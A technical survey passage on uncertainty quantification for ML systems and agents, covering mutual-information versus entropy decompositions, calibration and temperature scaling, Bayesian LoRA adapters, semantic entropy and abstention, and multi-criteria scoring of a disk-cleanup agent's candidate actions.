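Many researchers treat the average entropy as the aleatoric part of the uncertainty and the mutual information as the epistemic part. If that were right, a system could use the two numbers to tell whether it needs more training examples or a different kind of evidence.

### Why mutual information is a poor measure of ignorance

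Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept that the split is mathematically correct but reject this interpretation of it. Their main example is a system that knows nothing about a yes-or-no question and treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. All its uncertainty should be epistemic, but the split gives 0.28 bits of mutual information and 0.72 bits of average entropy.

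Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the samples give a probability of 0 and the other half give 1. These samples reflect a great deal of knowledge, because they rule out every probability except 0 and 1. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between predictions, not ignorance.

This affects where a designer can set a threshold. Complete ignorance about the folder would give a mutual information of 0.193 nats, only slightly more than the 0.159 nats from the five samples. With a threshold at half the theoretical maximum, about 0.35 nats, the agent would act even under complete ignorance.

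The average entropy is also flawed, because it estimates the true randomness using the same imperfect knowledge that mutual information is supposed to measure. A poorly trained network may assign high entropy to a predictable outcome. Wimmer and colleagues tested this by training image classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the available data. In three of four cases, the average entropy started high and fell as the data increased, when it should have stayed roughly level or risen toward the true value. In other tests, when they reduced images to as little as 3 × 3 pixels, accuracy collapsed but mutual information usually stayed very low.

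Using a finite number of networks also makes some combinations of average entropy and mutual information impossible, as Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*. If five networks are each completely certain about a yes-or-no question, mutual information can only be 0, 0.500 or 0.673 nats, depending on whether they split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2. These gaps occur only where the average entropy is at most log(2)/N for N networks, which is 0.139 nats for five.

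The limits matter most when the networks are confident. Suppose four networks give a probability of 0 and the fifth gives 0.10. The total entropy is 0.098 nats, of which 0.065 is average entropy and 0.033 is mutual information. No other set of five predictions with the same total entropy has higher mutual information, so a system that relied on the ratio would always attribute the uncertainty to randomness at this total. Christensen and colleagues prove this limit for two outcomes and conjecture that it extends to more.

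Larger networks tend to be more confident, which may partly explain why their mutual information shrinks. The same team trained image networks with 4 to 41 million parameters, and mutual information's share of total entropy fell to about 20% in the largest. Adding more networks to the ensemble raised the share. Kirsch proposed another possible cause in 2025, that a large network already averages over many smaller ones inside it, which would leave less disagreement between separate networks.

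### Whether the two kinds can be separated at all

A more basic objection is that "epistemic" can mean either uncertainty that the mutual information captures or uncertainty that more training data would remove, and these are not always the same. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that no classification of uncertainty can satisfy both definitions in every case. In its counterexample, no amount of data from the usual source can reduce the uncertainty, but a single observation from a different source removes it.

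A high mutual information score doesn't necessarily mean that more of the same data would help. In the backup example, the legal-hold field might be blank for every folder on the company's servers. A million more of these folders wouldn't show how the field affects deletion, so the networks could go on disagreeing about it, which would keep the score high. Reading the company's legal policy would resolve the question.

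*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) describes mutual information as an estimate of how far entropy would fall after unlimited new data. In tests on models simple enough to calculate exactly, the estimate could be far off when the model had seen little data, because it relied on the model's own poor predictions of what new data would look like.

The two parts are also correlated in tests on practical networks. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared many methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and found none that produced two cleanly separate estimates. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites benchmark results in which the two estimates had rank correlations of at least 0.88 on CIFAR-10. At that level, the second estimate adds little to the first. But the correlation can be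 much lower. The same paper reports 0.312 for a network trained from scratch, compared with 0.985 for a pretrained one.

### Proposed replacements

One alternative uses variance in place of entropy. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proposes calculating it separately for each possible outcome. For an outcome to which the samples give probabilities p₁ to p_S, the split is

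p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_s(1 − p_s) + variance of p_s

For the folder, this gives 0.184 = 0.129 + 0.056, allowing for rounding. The epistemic term, 0.056, is 30% of the total, close to the 29% from the entropy split.

Variance corrects one of the faults that Wimmer and colleagues identified. Mutual information is 0.04 bits when the plausible probabilities are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, but 0.08 bits when they are spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.85, although the two ranges are equally wide and have the same variance. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts the variance split and states that it also avoids the problem with complete ignorance. That is incorrect, because variance also measures conflict. It is 0.083 for an even spread from 0 to 1, but 0.25 for samples split equally between 0 and 1.

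Other replacements compare each pair of predictions. The expected pairwise Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0.372 for the five samples, is highly sensitive to very small probabilities. If the lowest sample were 0.0001 instead of 0.02, the divergence would rise to 0.636, while mutual information would rise only to 0.174. Gillis and Trappenberg describe a bounded version, based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, that prevents one extreme prediction from dominating. They do not claim that it detects unfamiliar inputs better. All the pairwise scores need more computation as the number of samples grows.

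A system can also learn the two quantities separately. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains one part of a network to predict reducible (epistemic) error and another to predict how ambiguous the labels are (aleatoric uncertainty). On five benchmarks, this greatly reduced the correlation between the two scores without harming accuracy. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) tested a related model and found that its epistemic score was higher for wrong answers, while its aleatoric score was nearly the same for right and wrong ones. The approach needs training data with evidence of ambiguity, such as disagreement between the people who labeled them, and a log of old backup folders would not normally contain such evidence.

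Bickford Smith and colleagues would replace the split with a calculation based on the decision the agent faces. The uncertainty is the loss the agent expects from its best action, and the reducible part is how much particular new data would lower that loss. For the less important folder, finding out which of the five samples is right gains 1.72 points. Losing the original folder would subtract 200 points, so moving the backups is at least as good as deleting them under all five samples, and the gain is zero. Mutual information is 0.159 nats in both cases, so it can't be used to tell in which case learning more is worthwhile.

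For a system that has to act, this is probably the best of the replacements, but it requires someone to put values on the outcomes. It also requires a model of what the new data would look like, and Bickford Smith and colleagues acknowledge that such models can be inaccurate.

### The case for keeping the split

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, argue that the various measures are not rivals, since each follows from a choice of loss function. They imagine drawing an outcome from a network's own prediction and penalizing it according to how improbable that outcome really is. With logarithmic loss, the average penalty divides into three parts:

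expected subjective risk = KL(p̄ ‖ p) + mutual information + average entropy

Here p is the true probability distribution, and the bias, KL(p̄ ‖ p), measures how far the average prediction p̄ is from p. Using squared error as the loss gives the variance split instead.

This answers the complaint that the measures are arbitrary, but it does not make mutual information a measure of ignorance. Alamri and colleagues agree that the labels depend on how one sets up the problem. If a developer plans to use one network chosen at random from an ensemble, disagreement within the ensemble is uncertainty about which network to use. If the developer instead uses the ensemble's average, this disagreement becomes part of the average's entropy.

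Some defenders accept that the boundary moves but still find the distinction useful. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) gives the example of a die, which is random only in a model that ignores exactly how it was thrown. The paper adds that in fundamental physics, some randomness may belong to the theory itself and not just to a simplified model of it. The die is the better comparison for most decisions an AI agent faces, because someone usually has the information the agent lacks.

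Mutual information also remains useful in active learning, where a system selects which examples people should label next. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that it worked better than total entropy for this task. They suggest this is because it approximates how much the next label would reduce uncertainty about the network's weights, even when it is a poor guide to long-run uncertainty.

### Calibration

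A predictive probability is useful for calculating expected utility only if it is roughly correct. In a well-calibrated system, for example, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a system is from this. It groups predictions by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

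Suppose the disk agent has made 100 predictions:

| Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.60 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 43 | 0.86 | 0.09 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.085. On average, the agent's confidence is 8.5 percentage points too high.

The ECE depends on how the answers are grouped. Suppose a system gives half its answers 70% confidence and the other half 90%, and is right 80% of the time in both halves. If each half is its own group, the ECE is 0.10, but if all the answers fall into one group, the errors cancel and the ECE is zero.

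Temperature scaling is a simple way to correct overconfidence. A classifier produces a raw score, or logit, for each outcome and converts these scores to probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides them all by a number T, which the developer chooses using examples held back from training:

p(y) = exp(z_y / T) / Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

A value of T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. In the example, T = 1.7 changes the average confidences from 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95 to about 0.56, 0.69 and 0.85, and the ECE falls to about 0.01. The most likely outcome stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Gillis and Trappenberg consider this a strong method given how little computation it needs, but note that newer networks are often better calibrated to begin with.

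### Why a calibrated system can still choose the wrong cases to defer

A confidence threshold works only if wrong answers have lower confidence than right ones, and calibration does not guarantee this. For example, three networks might each answer the same 100 questions and get 80 right.

- Network X gives every answer 80% confidence. Its ECE is zero, but no threshold can separate its errors from its correct answers. The system must act on all of them or defer them all.
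- Network Y gives 50 answers 98% confidence, of which 49 are right, and the other 50 answers 62% confidence, of which 31 are right. Its ECE is also zero. With a threshold of 90%, the system acts on half the cases and makes only one error.
- Network Z puts the answers into the same two groups as Y but gives them 70% and 55% confidence. Its ECE is 0.175. With a threshold of 60%, it performs exactly as well as Y.

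The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is a common measure of ranking. Here, it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. X scores 0.5, the same as guessing, while Y and Z both score 0.78.

Temperature scaling could not fix X, because it would change every answer's confidence by the same amount. With two outcomes, it never changes how a system ranks its cases. A developer who wants fewer errors after deferral should therefore measure ranking directly and not rely on a low ECE. Calibration does matter if the threshold is calculated from how much harm errors cause, because 98% confidence then has to mean a 2% chance of being wrong.

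### What happens to the scores under distribution shift

Both calibration and ranking can fail when the cases change. A developer chooses the temperature using familiar data, so it may not suit other data. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that good calibration on familiar cases is a weak predictor of calibration under shift. They cite a 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues in which confidence was accurate on familiar images but became misleading as the images grew more corrupted. Deep ensembles deteriorated more slowly than the other methods.

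Christensen and colleagues tested how well each score detects unfamiliar inputs by leaving three classes out of the training data and checking whether the score was higher for images from those classes. Larger networks and larger ensembles improved detection, but average entropy often detected the unfamiliar images better than mutual information did. In theory, mutual information should have the advantage, because training on the same data does not make networks agree on unfamiliar inputs, whereas average entropy should measure only randomness. The result is a reason not to use mutual information as the only trigger for deferral, although the test covered only two small image collections.

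The scores also depend on how the posterior is approximated. Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on irregular polygons. Uncertainty rose for both a deep ensemble and a Laplace approximation. With the Laplace approximation, nearly all the increase was in the epistemic part, while the ensemble's increase was split between the epistemic and aleatoric parts. The Laplace approximation's total entropy was also about five times the ensemble's, so a threshold that suits one method may be useless for the other.

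None of the scores can detect when all the networks agree but are wrong. Suppose ordinary training has pushed the weights for the legal-hold field to zero in all five networks. For a folder under a legal hold, each network gives a 2% chance that someone needs it, but the true chance is 90%. Mutual information and variance are zero, total entropy is only 0.098 nats, and the highest predictive probability is 0.98. Even after temperature scaling with T = 1.7, the confidence is 0.91, so the decision would pass a 90% threshold.

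In the formula from Alamri and colleagues, the expected subjective risk for this folder is 2.26 nats, of which the bias accounts for 2.16. The system can calculate the other 0.098 from its own predictions, but it cannot calculate the bias because it does not know the true probability. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) treats doubt about whether a model has the right variables and categories as a separate, "ontological" uncertainty, and points out that averaging over a fixed set of models does not account for it.

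Drawing more samples from the same networks would not help, because every sample would ignore the field. A detector that measures how far an input's features lie from the training data could also miss the folder if those features come from a network that ignores the field. A rule that defers the decision whenever a field that was always blank in training contains a value would catch the folder, but only if the system records that field. Many reasons for keeping a folder never appear in its metadata.

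## Measuring uncertainty in large language models

A large language model could give the disk agent information that access logs and file types lack, because it can read the owner's emails or the company's policy on legal holds before estimating whether anyone still needs the backups. Mutual information and variance would measure its uncertainty too, but they require posterior samples, which nobody can draw for all the weights of such a model. Developers instead either put a distribution over a small set of added weights or keep the weights fixed and estimate uncertainty from the model's answers and internal activity.

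### Why a posterior over all the weights is out of reach

A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so ten posterior samples would need 160 gigabytes. The full matrix for a Laplace approximation would have 6.4 × 10^19 entries. Producing the samples would be harder than storing them, since HMC is impractical even for a 20-layer image network. Most developers who adapt a language model also don't have its training text, so they can't calculate the probability of that text under each setting of the weights.

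Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes the problem much smaller. It freezes the pretrained weights W₀ of a layer and learns a correction, which is the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If a layer has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W₀ contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, A has 8 rows and B has 8 columns, so together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many as W₀. A Bayesian adapter puts a distribution over some of the numbers in A and B, draws several samples, adds each to the same W₀, and averages the resulting predictions.

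Every sample shares the pretrained weights W₀, so the samples give different predictions only where the fine-tuning data do not settle the answer. If the pretrained model has wrongly learned that companies never need backups older than a year, all the samples start from that error. Last-layer methods have the same weakness.

### Three Bayesian adapters

Laplace-LoRA (2024) starts with an ordinary trained adapter, θ̂, and fits a Gaussian around it:

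q(θ) = N(θ̂, (F + λI)⁻¹)

F measures how sharply the fit worsens as the adapter's weights change, and λ is the strength of the prior. The method treats both A and B as random and stores F in a compressed form. To make a prediction, it assumes that small changes to the adapter change the logits in proportion, which gives a Gaussian over the logits. It then draws samples from this Gaussian, converts them to probabilities and averages them, without running the network again for each sample.

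BLoB (Bayesian low-rank adaptation by backpropagation, 2024) makes only A random. It uses mean-field variational inference for A and trains B at the same time. A sample has the form

W = W₀ + B(M + S · ε)

where M contains the centers, S the widths and ε random noise. Training uses one sample per step. In use, the system usually draws ten samples, runs the whole network with each and averages the probabilities.

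Training-free Bayesianization (TFB, 2025) also makes only A random but needs no further training. It takes a trained adapter, rewrites it so that B's effect separates into independent directions, and adds noise to A. If B amplifies one direction four times as much as another, the first gets a quarter as much noise. A search then finds the largest overall noise level that worsens the fit on a chosen dataset by no more than a small amount set by the developer. The width of the distribution therefore depends on this limit.

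### What the Bayesian Adaptation Gym found

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods with simpler ones under the same conditions. The researchers used open Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters for text and 2 to 8 billion for tasks that include images. The adapters had rank 8. Methods that average predictions used ten samples, and the researchers repeated training with four random seeds.

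The comparison also includes ScalaBL, an earlier method by some of the same researchers. It places a distribution over only eight numbers per layer, which scale the adapter's eight components. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for the 8-billion-parameter models. OpenBookQA contains school science questions, Winogrande tests common sense, and MathVerse combines mathematics questions with diagrams.

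| Method | OpenBookQA | Winogrande, 160 training examples | Winogrande, 10,234 training examples | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 0.056 | 0.264 | 0.053 | 0.439 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.033 | 0.132 | 0.058 | 0.097 |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 0.057 | 0.252 | 0.052 | 0.222 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.071 | 0.177 | 0.023 | 0.069 |
| BLoB | 0.033 | 0.126 | 0.035 | 0.171 |
| TFB | 0.041 | 0.231 | 0.041 | 0.364 |
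| ScalaBL | 0.026 | 0.152 | 0.023 | 0.153 |

Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, matched BLoB on OpenBookQA and beat it on MathVerse. Samplawski and colleagues therefore recommend temperature scaling to developers who mainly want a well-calibrated classifier. They find Bayesian adapters most useful when the base model contains little knowledge of a subject and there are few training examples. With 160 Winogrande examples, BLoB was also more accurate than the ordinary adapter (73.9% against 71.7%). With 10,234 examples, the methods performed much more similarly.

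The comparison on small training sets favors temperature scaling more than it appears to. The method needs labeled examples held back from training, and the benchmark provides 30,164 of them for Winogrande, almost 200 times as many as the adapters were trained on in the smallest test. A developer with that many labeled examples would train on most of them. Fitting one number probably takes far fewer, but the benchmark doesn't test how few are enough.

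An ensemble of ten adapters barely improved calibration on OpenBookQA or Winogrande, although deep ensembles are among the best methods for networks trained from scratch. A likely reason is that the members share all the pretrained weights and so make similar mistakes. Laplace-LoRA was erratic. With it, the 8-billion-parameter model was right 88% of the time on ARC-Challenge, a set of harder science questions, but had an ECE of 0.429. Most of that error must be underconfidence, because a model with 88% accuracy can't be overconfident by more than 12 points on average.

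### Headroom

Samplawski and colleagues argue that the usual tests can't distinguish good methods from bad ones because fine-tuning hardly changes the model. They call the possible gain from fine-tuning "headroom". On ARC-Challenge, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 0.912 to 0.918, but the paper's more detailed table gives 0.912 after fine-tuning, which would mean no gain. On OpenBookQA, all the methods scored between 0.919 and 0.925. An adapter can't improve the model's accuracy much on such tests, so a Bayesian adapter becomes a computationally heavy way to recalibrate the model.

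The benchmark adds tasks with more room for improvement. In Circuit Logic, the model must decide whether a drawn circuit outputs true or false, and fine-tuning raised accuracy from 0.387 to 0.842. Since guessing would score about 0.5, part of this gain may come from correcting a systematic misreading of the task. In another new task, matching a plotted curve to its equation, accuracy rose from 0.673 to 0.966.

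The methods differed more where training data were scarce, so headroom alone does not explain the differences between them. On the equation task, which has 10,000 training examples, every method had an ECE between 0.011 and 0.026 with the 8-billion-parameter model, and the ordinary adapter had 0.016. On MathVerse, which has 1,465 training examples and little headroom, the ordinary adapter left accuracy almost unchanged but raised the negative log-likelihood from 1.749 to 4.757, because it became much more confident in its wrong answers. ScalaBL reached a negative log-likelihood of 1.072 and an accuracy of 58.4%, compared with 51.3% for the ordinary adapter.

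### Shift, active learning and cost

To test the methods on unfamiliar inputs, the team added increasing noise to medical scans and asked the model yes-or-no questions about them. Accuracy fell sharply for every method. At the highest noise level, ordinary adapters still had low entropy on the questions they got wrong, while BLoB, TFB, ScalaBL and Laplace-LoRA had much higher entropy. Temperature scaling again did about as well as those four methods.

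We can learn little about deferral from that result, because a method can raise entropy on wrong answers by raising it on all answers. Temperature scaling does that here, so it would not help an agent choose which scans to pass to a doctor.

Circuit Logic gives better evidence for Bayesian adapters. The team trained the smallest model on logical formulas, then tested it on the same kind of problem drawn as circuits. The ordinary adapter's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 62.5%, and its ECE rose from 0.031 to 0.126. Temperature scaling reduced that ECE only to 0.123, because the model was already well calibrated on the familiar formulas, so the fitted temperature had little to correct. BLoB had an ECE of 0.079 and TFB 0.033, though TFB was slightly less accurate. Temperature scaling did better in tests of models trained on OpenBookQA. With 8 billion parameters, it had a lower ECE than BLoB in four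 of five unfamiliar subjects.

The active learning test started with ten labeled equation problems. In each round, the team trained a new adapter, used it to score 1,000 unlabeled problems and added the ten most uncertain to the training set. They measured uncertainty by total entropy for ordinary adapters and by mutual information for Bayesian ones. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA achieved better log-likelihoods, and ScalaBL did especially well. Because each method trained on the examples it chose, the test doesn't show whether Bayesian adapters chose better examples or merely overfitted less.

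The main computational burden comes when the model is used. A method with ten samples runs the entire language model ten times, including all the frozen weights. Running the samples one after another keeps memory use close to that of an ordinary adapter. Laplace-LoRA avoids the repeated runs, but it needs far more memory as models grow and was still slower than an ordinary adapter. Training is less demanding, and a typical run took between 5 and 20 minutes.

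### Newer adapters

*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) makes both of the adapter's matrices, A and B, random by generating each from a smaller random matrix. A learned transformation lets the distribution take more complicated shapes than a bell curve. Training takes about 1.2 times as long as for an ordinary adapter. Prediction takes about 1.5 times as long with two samples and 2.8 times as long with four.

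The paper's headline figure is an 84% reduction in ECE, from 30.8% to 4.9%, but this compares Bayesian-LoRA with an ordinary adapter on one of six benchmarks. Bayesian-LoRA had the lowest ECE on only two of the six, and temperature scaling had a lower ECE than Bayesian-LoRA on two. Its results under larger shifts are more impressive. After training on OpenBookQA, it had the lowest ECE of nine methods in computer science, law and health, though not in engineering. In law its ECE was 16.5%, against 22.7% for temperature scaling. Its accuracy in law was only 37.9%, so even the best-calibrated model would have to defer most of those questions.

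*Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) introduces DALorRA, a method that randomly varies which parts of an adapter are used. A rank-8 adapter is the sum of eight simple components. DALorRA learns a probability of keeping each one, and each sample leaves some of them out. This adds 520 trainable parameters to a model with 8 billion parameters. Training was faster than for an ordinary adapter, but evaluation with ten samples took six to eight times as long.

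DALorRA had the lowest ECE on five of six familiar benchmarks. On college chemistry and physics, where accuracy was at most about 50%, other methods were better calibrated. The comparison omits temperature scaling, a simple method that did well in the Bayesian Adaptation Gym, so we can't tell whether DALorRA's added complexity was necessary. Learning the probabilities did help, since switching off components at random gave worse results.

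### Agreement among sampled answers

Most of these tests use multiple-choice questions, where the model gives a probability for each option. But an agent usually has to produce free text, and the probability of any one sentence is low even when its meaning is almost certain. A model might split its probability between "the payroll team" and "payroll" while being sure who uses the folder.

A simple alternative is to generate several answers to the same question, with some randomness in the choice of words, and measure how often they agree. This works with a single set of weights and needs no access to them. However, exact matching undercounts agreement because it treats different wordings of the same answer as different answers.

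Semantic entropy fixes this by grouping the answers by meaning before calculating entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*, put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a language model. Suppose the disk agent asks ten times who still uses the backup folder:

| Answer | Times given | Meaning |
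|---|---|---|
| The payroll team | 3 | Payroll |
| Payroll | 2 | Payroll |
| People in payroll use it | 1 | Payroll |
| The auditors | 2 | Auditors |
| The audit team | 1 | Auditors |
| Nobody | 1 | Nobody |

The most common wording accounts for 30% of the answers, and the entropy over wordings is 1.696 nats. Grouping by meaning gives shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, so the semantic entropy is

−(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.898 nats

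Even these groups are too fine for the decision. Payroll and the auditors are both reasons to keep the folder, so nine of the ten answers support keeping it. Grouping the answers by the action they support gives an entropy of only 0.325 nats. The right grouping depends on what the agent will do with the answer. Grouping by meaning alone could make the agent delay a decision even when all the likely answers support the same action.

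Agreement and semantic entropy, like mutual information and variance, do not detect errors that the model makes consistently. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that their method detects arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, but not systematic ones. The measures can also indicate high uncertainty when the model knows the answer, for example if a question has several correct answers.

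Sampling the weights as well as the words might reveal disagreements that don't appear with a single set of weights. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement between answers on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended quiz questions, by generating answers from different posterior samples and counting exact matches. DALorRA's AUROC was 82.1% and BLoB's 81.9%, a difference well within the variation between runs. The reported comparison covers only Bayesian adapters, so it doesn't show whether sampling the weights adds anything to ordinary repeated sampling.

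### Stated confidence and probes

The easiest measure to obtain is the model's own stated confidence, such as "I am 90% sure". In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) instead showed the model its proposed answer, asked whether it was true, and used the probability the model assigned to the word "True" as the confidence. Either method takes at most one extra question.

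A percentage stated by a model is generated text, and it need not match how often the model is right. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2024) found that models mostly stated values between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. This makes a deferral threshold hard to set. If an agent gives 95% for nearly every folder, it defers almost none of them at a threshold of 90% and almost all of them at 96%.

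A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that predicts from the model's internal activations whether its answer is right. It adds almost no computation and can detect signals that don't appear in the text. But it needs access to the model's internals and training examples with known correct answers, and it may learn signs of difficulty that are specific to those examples. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness, which removes the need for correct answers. These probes generalized better to unfamiliar data than probes trained on correctness, but, like semantic entropy itself, they miss errors the model makes consistently.

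### Whether models decline when they should

A good uncertainty score is of little use if the model answers even when its uncertainty is high. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions with no known answer, missing information or false premises. Larger models were little better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training for step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which such training emphasizes. A carefully written system prompt increased abstention but did not solve the problem.

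Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict this in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They found that reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated than that of their ordinary counterparts in 33 of 36 settings. Both findings can be true, because calibration on answerable questions is a different skill from noticing that a question has no answer. A reasoning model might accurately estimate its chance of solving an equation, yet invent a retention date when nobody has given it one. Developers should therefore test an agent on incomplete instructions as well as on questions with known answers.

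Other kinds of post-training can also harm calibration. In OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), the ECE on a set of multiple-choice questions rose from 0.007 to 0.074 after post-training. Factual questions remained difficult for later models. *AA-Omniscience* (Artificial Analysis, 2025) gave models credit for right answers, an equal penalty for wrong ones and nothing for declining. Only three models scored above zero in the results published in November 2025, so the rest had given at least as many wrong answers as right ones. These scores may not apply to the stronger models released since.

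The results from Samplawski and colleagues suggest that larger models are better calibrated mainly on familiar questions. As Qwen3 grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the ordinary adapter's ECE on OpenBookQA's school science questions fell steadily from 0.209 to 0.046. On physics questions, the same adapters' ECE ranged from 0.256 to 0.379 and was still 0.274 for the largest model. If a developer chose a confidence threshold using OpenBookQA, the largest model would pass far more wrong physics answers than the developer expected.

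## Scoring several candidate outputs against several criteria

The disk agent's three actions differ in several respects, so the system scores each one on four criteria. Any of the three can rank first, depending on how the system combines the twelve scores.

### Generating the candidates

Systems usually get candidates by sampling several answers to the same request from a language model. These are often versions of one idea. For example, twenty proposals for freeing disk space might all delete the backups. Asking for a list of different options in one answer gives more variety, but the list may still lack a safe option. Designers can guarantee one by adding fixed candidates, such as deleting only temporary files, to every list. Some systems also revise the leading candidate and score it again.

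### Who assigns the scores

Many systems use a reward model, which is a network trained to predict which of two outputs people prefer. It gives each output a number r, and the difference between two numbers gives the predicted preference:

p(people prefer B to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_B − r_A)))

If one output leads another by 1 point, about 73% of people would prefer it, and if it leads by 2 points, about 88% would. A designer can train a separate reward model for each criterion, or one model with several outputs. The single model needs less computation, but its outputs share most of their weights, so they can have the same errors.

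A general-purpose language model can also act as the judge if it has a rubric, a written description of each criterion and what each score means. A rubric for reversibility might award 10 points if one command undoes the action and 1 point if nobody can undo it. This method needs no training data, and the designer can change the criteria by editing the text.

Some criteria can be scored without a model. A program can calculate storage costs from a price list and look up whether the agent has permission to delete a folder. Such checks are usually more reliable than a judge's score.

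### Scales and normalization

Suppose the disk agent's three actions get these scores from 0 to 10. Higher is always better, so a high score for cost means the action has a low cost.

| Action | Task | Reversibility | Authority | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: delete the backups | 9 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| B: move them to cheaper storage | 7 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| C: delete only temporary files | 4 | 7 | 9 | 8 |

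Raw measurements rarely share a scale. For example, free space is measured in gigabytes and cost in dollars. Min-max normalization, a popular solution, scores candidates on each criterion from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, with the others spaced proportionally in between.

But the result then depends on which candidates are on the list. With equal weights, the scores in the table average 6 for A, 7.25 for B and 7 for C, so B wins. After min-max normalization, the averages are 0.50, 0.59 and 0.63, so C wins. Option D is the same as B but with a more expensive storage provider, and scores 7, 9, 8 and 1. Nobody would choose D over B, but adding it widens the range of cost scores and puts B back in first place, with 0.71 against 0.66 for C. A fixed scale with a written meaning for each score avoids this problem.

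Reward models have a different problem with scale. Their training data only show which of two answers to the same request is better, so all of a model's scores for that request could shift by any constant and still fit the data equally well. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that this makes it meaningless to take the minimum or median across several models, because the lowest score may come from the model with the lowest constant. They solve this by adding a small penalty during training that keeps the sum of each pair's scores close to zero.

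### Aggregation rules

**Weighted sum.** This rule multiplies each score by the weight of its criterion and adds the results:

V(a) = w₁s₁(a) + w₂s₂(a) + … + w_m s_m(a)

With weights of 0.6 for the task, 0.1 for reversibility, 0.1 for authority and 0.2 for cost, A scores 7.8, B 6.9 and C 5.6. The agent would delete the backups, because A's high scores for task and cost make up for its score of 1 for reversibility. The result is also sensitive to the weights. If the designers moved 0.1 from the task to reversibility, B would win by 7.1 to 7.0.

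The **worst-criterion** rule ranks candidates by their lowest score, which is 1 for A, 5 for B and 4 for C, so B wins. Under this rule, strengths can't make up for a serious weakness. But it ignores the other scores, and it makes sense only if a 5 for cost is as bad as a 5 for reversibility.

**Minimum standards.** The designers set minimum scores for some criteria and remove every candidate that scores below any of them. If reversibility and authority must both be at least 6, A drops out, and B wins if the agent then picks the highest task score. If every criterion must be at least 6, all three candidates fail, which gives a system that can defer a reason to do so. A rule that only ranks candidates always returns a winner, even when every candidate is bad.

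With a **fixed order of priority**, the agent compares candidates on the most important criterion and uses the next one only to break ties. If authority comes first, C wins with 9 points to B's 8. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) favors this structure for instructions that a system must never trade away, and suggests, for example, that a developer's instructions could always take priority over a user's. A weighted sum with finite weights cannot guarantee this, because a large enough gain on other criteria could outweigh the instruction.

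However, a tiny difference on the first criterion overrides all the others. B frees far more space than C but loses because it scores one point lower on authority. The rule therefore works better when the first criterion is a yes-or-no condition, such as whether the agent has permission.

One candidate **Pareto-dominates** another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. B dominates D, so the agent can discard D without deciding how much any criterion matters. None of A, B and C dominates another. Dominance becomes rarer with more criteria, so this rule is better for shortening a list of candidates than for choosing one.

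Outranking methods compare the candidates in pairs. In PROMETHEE, as Cebesoy and colleagues describe it, each comparison on a criterion gives a preference value between 0 and 1. The designer chooses how this value depends on the gap between the two scores. For example, it might rise steadily from 0, reach 1 at a gap of 5 points, and stay there for larger gaps. The method then takes the weighted sum of these values across the criteria for each pair.

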